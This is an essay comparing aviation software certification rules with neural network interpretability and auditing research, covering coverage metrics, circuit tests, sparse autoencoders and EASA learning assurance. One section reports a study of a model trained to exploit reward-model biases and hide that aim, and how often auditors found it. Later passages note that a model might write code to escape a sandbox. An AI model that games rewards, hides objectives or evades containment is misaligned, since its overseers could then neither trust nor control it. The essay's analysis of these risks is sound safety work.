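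In 2018 Aravantinos and Diehl could reasonably say that nobody knew how to interpret a single neuron's role in a trained network. Researchers have since done this for some small networks, including the modular addition network and the weight-sparse models. In those networks, a reviewer could trace a description to particular weights.

### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage fails on networks for a different reason. The program that runs a network is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, with hardly any decisions. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier research in which one randomly chosen input executed all the code. An applicant could meet the DO-178C coverage objectives this way, but the result would be almost meaningless, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and the loops are the same whatever the weights are.

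In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which counts units instead of lines of code. A unit is covered if at least one test input makes its output exceed a chosen threshold. If a set of photographs covers 700 of a network's 1,000 units, neuron coverage is 70%.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to neural networks. It treats a unit as a decision and the units that feed it from the previous layer as its conditions. One version of the measure requires two test inputs for each connected pair of units. Between the two inputs, both units must switch between on and off, and every other unit in the earlier layer must stay in the same state.

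The analogy with MC/DC is weak because a unit can stay on while its value changes. Suppose a later unit computes 2*a* + *b* − 1 from two earlier units *a* and *b*, and is on when the result is positive. Changing *a* from 1 to 0 while *b* stays at 0.5 lowers the result from 1.5 to −0.5, so *a* clearly switched the later unit. Moving from *a* = 0.1, *b* = 2 to *a* = 0, *b* = 0.5 also satisfies the rule, because *a* goes from on to off, *b* stays on, and the result falls from 1.2 to −0.5. But nearly all of that fall comes from *b*. In the spoiler example, weight on the wheels is either present or absent, so holding it fixed does isolate the other conditions.

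These measures would still be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more faults, but the evidence for this is poor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural images and the number of them that a network got wrong. They suspected that earlier successes came from searching for inputs designed to fool the network, which would find errors whatever the coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test inputs by rewarding higher neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

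This is less surprising if units are polysemantic. A program branch that has never run contains behaviour that nobody has seen, but a network unit that responds to both fur and runway lights counts as covered after a photograph of a dog, even if no test has included runway lights. The four responses to uncovered code also have no equivalent for an uncovered unit. An engineer can't write a requirement for it, and removing it may change the network's behaviour on other inputs.

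Later measures have tried to use more information. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) considers how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, including how units vary together, instead of whether each unit passed a threshold. Dmitriev and colleagues described research on coverage for aviation as often in its infancy, and noted that nobody had shown systematically how the new methods would fill the gaps in existing standards. A measure that counted identifiable features instead of units would be closer to the aim of DO-178, but it would be only as complete as the list of features.

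### Three tests for a circuit

Circuit researchers have tests that resemble the FAA study's three questions. The best-known early example of their use is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer, Mary, is the indirect object.

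The researchers found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this to make later heads attend less to John, and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences with other names. They measured performance as the model's score for Mary minus its score for John.

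They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness**: the circuit alone should perform about as well as the whole model.
- **Completeness**: if the same heads are removed from the circuit and from the whole model, the two should still perform alike.
- **Minimality**: every head in the circuit should matter, at least once some of the others are gone.

The average score difference was 3.56 for the whole model and 3.10 for the circuit, or 87% of the whole model's. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and 3.10 makes it about 22 times as likely.

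The completeness test is needed because a network may have redundant parts. Suppose that either of two heads can do a job and an analyst finds only one. The circuit with that head works perfectly, but if the analyst removes the head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works using the other head. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When the researchers disabled the three heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. They added these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them was also faithful but failed the completeness test. The final circuit did well when they removed random groups of heads, but a deliberate search found groups whose removal still made the circuit and the model perform very differently.

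The names of these criteria match the FAA study's only roughly. Completeness is closest to "necessary", because both concern whether the lower layer contains something that the upper one omits. Minimality rules out items in the explanation that contribute nothing, which are rather like requirements that no code implements. Faithfulness is closest to "correct", although a circuit can be faithful even when the analyst is wrong about what each head does.

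The tests also apply to one task at a time. A head that has no effect on the Mary and John task may be essential for French grammar or may do something harmful, and none of the three tests would reveal this. The researchers also left the model's MLP layers in place throughout, and these contain about twice as many weights as its attention heads. An avionics reviewer would ask about every part of the program. The equivalent for a network would be a circuit for each thing it does, but nobody has a list of everything a network does.

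The scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in the method could alter the scores considerably. A score of 87% therefore reflects both the circuit and the test. Coverage tools used in certification can similarly disagree, but engineers can settle that by comparing the tools with a definition in DO-178.

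### How much remains unexplained

For large models, researchers can estimate how much a dictionary of features misses. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's internal values, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues later trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of about 22%. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the field is improving.

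An OpenAI study, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), measured the loss by its effect on the model's performance. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's internal values, then ran GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of those values. The modified model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The part that the dictionary missed presumably contained much of what GPT-4 had learned from the additional training.

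Templeton and colleagues found that Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that are rare in the training text seem most likely to be missing. This is a problem for safety work, because an unintended function may well be active only in rare circumstances.

The 65% and 78% figures for these dictionaries are percentages of variation, not of code, so they are not comparable to coverage in the sense of DO-178. No such percentage could satisfy DO-178 by itself, because an applicant with 99% statement coverage still has to explain the last 1% line by line. The applicant can put each of those lines into one of four categories. Analysts have no such categories for the error nodes in an attribution graph, and know little about the error beyond its size and which results it affects.

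### Proofs that have to include the remainder

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy. Whatever an explanation leaves out makes the proof longer or the guaranteed accuracy lower. The networks had one attention layer and no MLP layers, and their task was to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million.

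The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the work grows enormously with larger inputs. An analyst who understands the network can do less work. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. If the analyst can show from the weights how much more strongly the head attends to larger numbers, and that copying works for each number, they can check numbers in small groups instead of every possible set of four.

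The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks, each trained from a different random start. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than it achieved. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation guaranteed an accuracy closer to the true one.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights left unexplained. A table of weights may consist of a simple pattern plus small deviations with no apparent structure. Suppose an output adds up 64 such deviations, each of size 0.01. If their signs are effectively random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.08. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 0.64. In a network with several steps, the allowances at each step multiply, and the guarantee soon becomes useless. Gross and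 colleagues identify this accumulation as a key difficulty for the approach.

For certification, such a proof has an advantage over a faithfulness score because it covers every input and requires the analyst to limit what the parts nobody understands could do. Similarly, an applicant may leave deactivated code in a program after showing that it won't run by accident. But the method has so far worked on very small networks with exactly defined tasks. A proof of accuracy also needs a definition of the right answer, so it would do little for a model whose job is to write useful emails.

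### Searching for a planted objective

If analysts can't account for every part of a large model, they can still look for the parts that matter most. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They deliberately trained a language model at Anthropic to have an unintended function, then asked other researchers to find it.

The function was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it is unsuitable. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited biases from the documents that it had never been rewarded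 for exploiting, which is evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified it, using sparse autoencoder features, attempts to elicit the objective from the model, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not identify the objective.

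In avionics terms, the fourth team could only run tests, while the others also had the code and some of the development records. The result supports the FAA rule that someone must look inside software at level C and above. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the invented documents described the biases openly. A developer auditing its own model would normally have the training data too, but an objective that arose by accident might not be described in any documents.

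This kind of audit could also answer CAST's demand for evidence that a method works, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. However, four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers repeated the exercise many times with AI agents as the investigators. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. At these rates, an agent's failure to find a hidden objective is very weak evidence that the model has none.

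## Approval without reconstruction: service history, lower criticality and aviation's rules for machine learning

An audit that misses a planted objective more than half the time cannot account for every part of a network. But aviation authorities have not always required applicants to account for every part of a program. A company with undocumented code could also point to years of trouble-free use, confine the code to jobs where a failure would do little harm, or design the rest of the system to contain its failures.

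*Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study* (Krodel, 2001) examined these alternatives for the FAA. Krodel asked people in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and the elevator industry how they dealt with software they had bought without its development records. Reverse engineering was one of the popular techniques. Krodel warned that it could take as much effort as developing new software, and that nobody could be sure the reconstructed data was free of errors. He thought few if any of the techniques would be enough alone.

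### Credit for years of service

DO-178 lists product service history as an alternative method, so an applicant can offer a component's past use as evidence. The applicant has to show that the past use resembles the new one, that the software did not change during that period, and that people would have noticed and reported its failures.

Resemblance matters in cases like the system that opened a door with two pulses. Years of successful use with its original heavy latch would have been no evidence of how it would behave with the lighter one.

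Krodel found that service records are often poor. Vendors' error databases tend to mix several releases and configurations, which makes it hard to tell how long any one version has run. Reports are vague about what happened, and even the makers of the most critical avionics have trouble reproducing problems from them. A vendor that never meant its product for safety work also has a motive to conceal bad experiences with it.

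Even a service record with no failures supports only a limited claim about reliability. If a component fails at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. *T* hours without a failure therefore support, at 95% confidence, a claim that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*T*.

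Authorities set approximate limits on how often a failure condition may occur on a large airliner. The table shows how many failure-free hours would support each limit, and how long a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take to accumulate them.

| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About five weeks |
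| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

These limits apply to the aircraft's systems, and DO-178 does not assign a failure rate to software at any level. The table shows only how much flying an applicant would need if service hours were the only evidence. A single failure during the period raises the 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If only one failure in ten is reported to the vendor, the applicant needs ten times as many hours for the same claim. Any significant change to the software may restart the count.

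Krodel reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thought statistical treatment of service records would probably suit only software whose failures are major or less severe. He also noted that long use is like a large number of random tests, which cannot prove that no faults remain.

In one of his examples, a supplier to small-aircraft manufacturers had based a level D product on Microsoft's Windows NT. It had sold more than 200 units, and the product had been in operation for over three years. If 200 units had each flown 500 hours a year for three years without a failure, the total would be 300,000 hours, just enough for the first row of the table. The true total was probably lower, because the supplier would have sold the units over time. The supplier also argued that Windows NT was so widely used that its problems were well known, but it left this argument out of its certification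 case.

### Level D, where nobody reviews the design

The Windows NT supplier did not need that argument because its product was at level D. The supplier had not asked Microsoft for requirements, design data or code, and Microsoft took no part in the approval.

The FAA explained how such approvals work in chapter 8 of Order 8110.49, its instructions to certification staff. At level D, the main aims are to investigate thoroughly what the software does and to control its versions. DO-178B had 28 objectives for this level, and some confused applicants. For example, applicants had to develop low-level requirements, but no level D objective required anyone to check that they were correct.

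The FAA treated the objective of developing low-level requirements as implicitly satisfied if tests showed that the finished program met its high-level requirements and handled abnormal inputs. The applicant did not also have to show that somebody had developed low-level requirements and traced them to the high-level ones. The FAA treated the software architecture and source code similarly, reasoning that object code could not exist unless source code had existed first.

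The chapter is not entirely consistent. According to its explanation, reviewers need not confirm that the low-level requirements were developed, but its procedure has them confirm that the requirements exist, without judging their quality. DO-178C removed most of the difficulty by dropping the level D objectives for low-level requirements and source code. The FAA deleted the chapter when it revised the order in 2018.

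Krodel describes another level D project, in which an avionics company used a commercial operating system called RTXC and received only the object code and the user's manual. The company chose a few of the system's functions and tested them against the manual. It was unsure whether tasks with the same priority would run in a predictable order, so it gave every task a different priority.

Like the Ada language manual in Verocel's project, the manual described intended behaviour independently of the code, so the company could write meaningful tests without reconstructing anything. But it tested only the functions it planned to use, and only under normal conditions. A harmful function that the manual omitted could have escaped notice. That risk is acceptable at Level D because the worst result is a minor failure.

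### Designs that contain a failure

The level depends on how a failure of the component could affect the aircraft, so an applicant can sometimes lower it by changing the system around the component. The FAA's example is a navigation system that runs on a commercial operating system. Losing navigation is a minor failure in this example, but misleading navigation is usually a major one. If the applicant can show that an operating system fault can cause only a loss of navigation, and not misleading navigation, the operating system needs to meet only level D.

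The applicant must also consider simultaneous failures. If both of an aircraft's navigation units run the same operating system, one fault could disable both, which may be worse than losing one. The protection has to meet the objectives of the most critical software in the system, so the applicant documents a small barrier to a high standard instead of documenting a large unfamiliar product.

Krodel lists several kinds of barrier. Partitioning keeps one program from altering another's memory or using up its processor time. A watchdog timer resets or shuts down a system that stops responding. A "worm wrapper" encodes data before it passes through the untrusted component and decodes it afterwards. If the wrapper includes an error check, a corrupted altitude would fail it, and the display could go blank instead of showing the wrong number. In "model following", a simple model of the component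 runs beside it, and the system rejects outputs that differ too much from the model's.

A neural network that estimates stopping distance could have a monitor of this last kind. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by at most 4 metres per second every second needs at least 70²/(2 × 4), or about 613 metres, to stop. An ordinary program could reject any shorter estimate. But if the real distance is 1,050 metres and the network predicts 700, the monitor will accept an estimate that is a third too low. It checks only against the physical limit, and would need information about the runway surface and the brakes to catch errors like this.

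This option suits some tasks much better than others. A monitor can easily check a number against a formula, but it cannot tell that a network has missed an obstacle unless it has another sensor or method for finding obstacles. Engineers are still developing the approach for networks, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents it as a way to certify them by design.

A second network could also check the first. The same paper cites a level C project that uses two dissimilar networks in this way to classify runway signs. The benefit depends on the two networks failing on different signs. Krodel reports evidence that independent teams writing the same program tend to make related mistakes, and two networks trained on the same photographs could easily fail on the same signs.

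### Dmitriev's route for a neural network

Dmitriev and colleagues found it practically impossible to trace trained weights to functions, but in the same paper they showed how an applicant could get a network approved under the existing rules. They treat training as part of designing the aircraft system, before software development begins. The software team then receives a finished network and uses it as the low-level requirements. The network can serve this purpose because a programmer can write code from its list of multiplications and additions without further information.

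The high-level requirement is the engineers' written statement of what the network must do, such as which signs it must recognise and how often. Testers write their tests from it as usual.

The problems with traceability and coverage now affect only the low-level requirements and the code. The same is true of a third problem, that reviewers cannot judge whether the weights are accurate and consistent. At level D, no objective requires the applicant to solve any of these problems. The objectives for planning, version control and quality assurance still apply, and Dmitriev and colleagues think a network could meet them at any level.

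Their reading of the standard seems sound, but it shows only that the standard permits the network, not that anyone understands it. If the weights are low-level requirements, they are an extreme case of requirements that restate the code, which Romanski and colleagues wanted authorities to forbid. At level D the rule has no effect because nobody reviews low-level requirements, but at level C all three problems return.

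The scheme also removes the comparison between system requirements and high-level software requirements. The same written statement serves as both, so Dmitriev and colleagues regard the objective that the two agree as automatically met. In the thrust reverser example, this comparison exposed the two dangerous readings of HR1.7. A team using the scheme would have to catch such mistakes when it reviews the system requirements, before training starts.

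Dmitriev and colleagues exclude networks that continue learning in flight, as does *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023). If the weights change after approval, the network on the aircraft is no longer the one that was tested.

### Learning assurance

European regulators wanted rules that would also work above level D. EASA began with the CoDANN studies ("Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks"), which it ran jointly with the Swiss company Daedalean. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* credits the first study with defining a "learning assurance" framework. According to Gariel and colleagues' summary of the recommendations, developers should verify the data, the learning process and the finished model separately. They should be able to trace the data to its origin, repeat the training,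 and show that the model performs adequately when it runs.

In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA argued that engineers cannot derive a network's behaviour from requirements step by step. Assurance therefore has to shift to showing that the data is correct and representative, and that the network will perform well on data it has never seen. EASA also wanted to open the black box "as much as practicable".

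Aircraft development is usually drawn as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA's diagram for machine learning is a W, with the extra strokes covering the learning process. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the version used in an upcoming industry standard, where the first V covers designing and validating the model, and the second covers implementing it on the aircraft's hardware and verifying it there. The second V matters because a network that worked in the laboratory may behave slightly differently after engineers round its weights to fit a smaller processor.

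The value of evidence from data depends on how well the team has described the conditions the data should cover, which engineers call the operational design domain. For a network that finds runways, these conditions might include the distance, the angle of approach, the visibility, the position of the sun and the state of the markings. Four distances, three angles, four visibility bands, five sun positions and three marking states make 720 combinations. The team has to decide which of them can occur, collect enough images of each, and specify what the aircraft does outside the domain.

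Tests drawn from the domain will never include a combination that the team left out, just as with the amber light that was missing from the interface specification. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German aerospace centre DLR, also finds that EASA gives limited guidance on how to get from the operating conditions of the whole system to the domain of the learned component, and from there to the network.

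Gariel and colleagues, who worked at the autonomous flight company Xwing, describe how a developer might organise the data. One set of images is for training and improving the network. A separate certification set should ideally come from an independent party, or at least from different flights. Requirements specify maximum rates of missed aircraft and false alarms, with separate limits for situations such as poor light or a nearby aircraft.

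Statistical evidence of this kind has the same limit as service history. To support a claim that the network misses no more than one nearby aircraft in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. Images are easier to collect than encounters, but images from the same encounter are not independent. If each encounter lasts 30 seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, 300,000 images come from only 1,000 encounters. If the network misses nothing in those, the developer can claim only that its miss rate is no more than 3 in 1,000. Engineers can add a radar or a monitor so that the network is allowed a higher miss rate, but they cannot show by testing that it meets the rates in the lower rows of the table.

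### What explainability means to EASA

EASA's guidance for machine learning covers both explainability and learning assurance. In it, an explanation is mainly something a person can use. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes it as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

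A pilot might need to know that glare has lowered a runway detector's confidence, and an investigator might need the images the detector received and the outputs it gave before an incident. But neither needs to know which units in the network respond to glare.

EASA also sorts applications by the human's role, using levels that are separate from the software levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems take decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. A Level 1 assistant is not automatically low in criticality, because a pilot may act on a wrong suggestion, and EASA warns that people can trust such systems too much.

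### Where the rules stood in October 2026

None of these documents was yet a finished standard for approving neural networks.

| Document | What it covers | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
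| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published November 2025; still a proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use AI | Draft |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Plan for developing methods of assurance | Published 2024 |

EASA wrote this Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) to put the European Union's AI Act into effect in aviation and to create a general framework that could later extend to all its domains. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular domains. In its September paper, EASA listed only the first notice among its recent work. The concept papers are guidance, and EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last in its current plan.

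EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE are writing the industry standard together. It matters most to applicants, because authorities are likely to recognise it as a way of complying with the rules, as they did DO-178. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The publication target was then the end of 2025, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still a draft on 2 October.

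*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how the draft departs from DO-178C. Applicants would show that the operational design domain is complete, rather than the requirements. They would trace data and model versions instead of code, and offer statistical limits on performance instead of exact behaviour. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for AI governance documents, but this summary fits EASA's approach.

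The FAA's roadmap separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with low-stakes applications. FAA staff have worked with the standards committees. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites a presentation on a joint initiative, given at the FAA's roadmap meeting in November 2024.

### Whether reverse engineering of a network earns credit

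In its September account of its framework, EASA asks for evidence about requirements, data, testing, robustness, monitoring and version control. It does not ask applicants to reconstruct how a trained network works, and it describes no credit for doing so. In 2023, Gariel and colleagues considered interpretability research and concluded that it could not give engineers the level of understanding they have of ordinary software. This was one of their reasons for proposing a framework based on data and testing.

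An applicant could still offer a reconstruction as supporting evidence. If analysts found that a runway detector depended on the shadow of a particular control tower, the developer would have good reason to collect more images and retrain. This would help with learning assurance even if no objective referred to circuits. It would be much harder to argue that the reconstruction replaced other evidence, for example that the team could collect fewer images because it understood the network.

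Aviation already has a rule for that kind of claim, although it concerns software tools. In chapter 9 of the same order, the FAA had applicants ask whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, whether its output would go unchecked, and whether it eliminated, reduced or automated a step that DO-178 requires. If all three answers were yes, the applicant had to qualify the tool by writing down what it should do and demonstrating that it did so. EASA applies the same principle to AI tools.

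A dictionary of features that an applicant used to argue that a network had no unintended functions would meet all three conditions. The applicant would have to state what the dictionary could detect and show that it did. The planted-objective experiments suggest how to run such a demonstration, but an agent that finds the objective 13% of the time would qualify only for a very modest claim. According to Zietsman, DO-330, the current standard for tools, requires a changed tool to be requalified, with an analysis of how much of the earlier evidence still holds. Analysts who trained a new dictionary for each version of a network would have to requalify it each time.

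### What frontier developers offer instead

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, do not face a certification authority like the FAA. They argue that their models are safe in system cards and similar reports. Some use the term "safety case" for an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers usually argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, that safeguards such as filters and monitoring prevent the harm, or that tests show the model does not tend to behave badly. Interpretability contributes to the third argument, as in Anthropic's assessments, but none of the three depends on a full reconstruction of the model.

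These arguments have counterparts in aviation. Showing that a model cannot cause a harm is like showing that a component's worst failure is minor, and restricting a model's access to files and networks is like partitioning. The resemblance is only partial. Avionics engineers assume that a faulty program's errors are not aimed at getting past the partition, but a model that can write code might produce a way around the restriction. The FAA's condition that a barrier should meet the standard of the most critical thing it protects would be a sensible minimum here, although it was not written for software that might do this.

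Developers can also point to heavy use of their models, which looks like service history on a scale no aircraft component could match. Suppose one model has had a billion conversations and nobody has seen a certain serious failure. By the same arithmetic as before, the failure rate is at most 3 per billion conversations. If that held, it would be impressive, though a model with a billion conversations a day could still fail about three times a day.

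The conditions on service history would remove most of its force:

- **Version.** Each new model has different weights. A developer that replaces its model after a few months has to start counting again, and the record of the old model is evidence about the new one only if somebody can show that they behave alike.
- **Relevance.** A billion conversations about recipes and homework are poor evidence about a model that runs a company's computers unattended. The record would count only for similar uses.
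- **Reporting.** A crashed display is obvious, but a subtly wrong medical answer may never reach the developer. A model that concealed a hidden objective would leave a clean record until somebody noticed.
- **Chance.** The arithmetic assumes that failures happen at random. People who want a model to help with a crime will try one wording after another until something works, so the rate among ordinary users does not limit the rate among them.

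A developer could meet these conditions for a narrow claim. If a company used one frozen version to sort customers' emails, logged every result, had people check a random sample and kept the model away from everything else, a year's record would be reasonable evidence that the model could keep sorting them. This resembles the record the Windows NT supplier was collecting for its level D product. It would not support giving the same model control of anything whose failure could kill people, and a new version would need its own record.

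Companies that build on somebody else's model also face the same problem as the buyer of RTXC. They receive a product and a manual, and the vendor may change the product without consulting them. Krodel noted that the American medical regulator let vendors file information about their software confidentially, so that the regulator could use it to assess a device without competitors seeing it. A similar arrangement would let a developer share training records, test results and interpretability findings with an assessor, and let the company building a product rely on the assessor's review.
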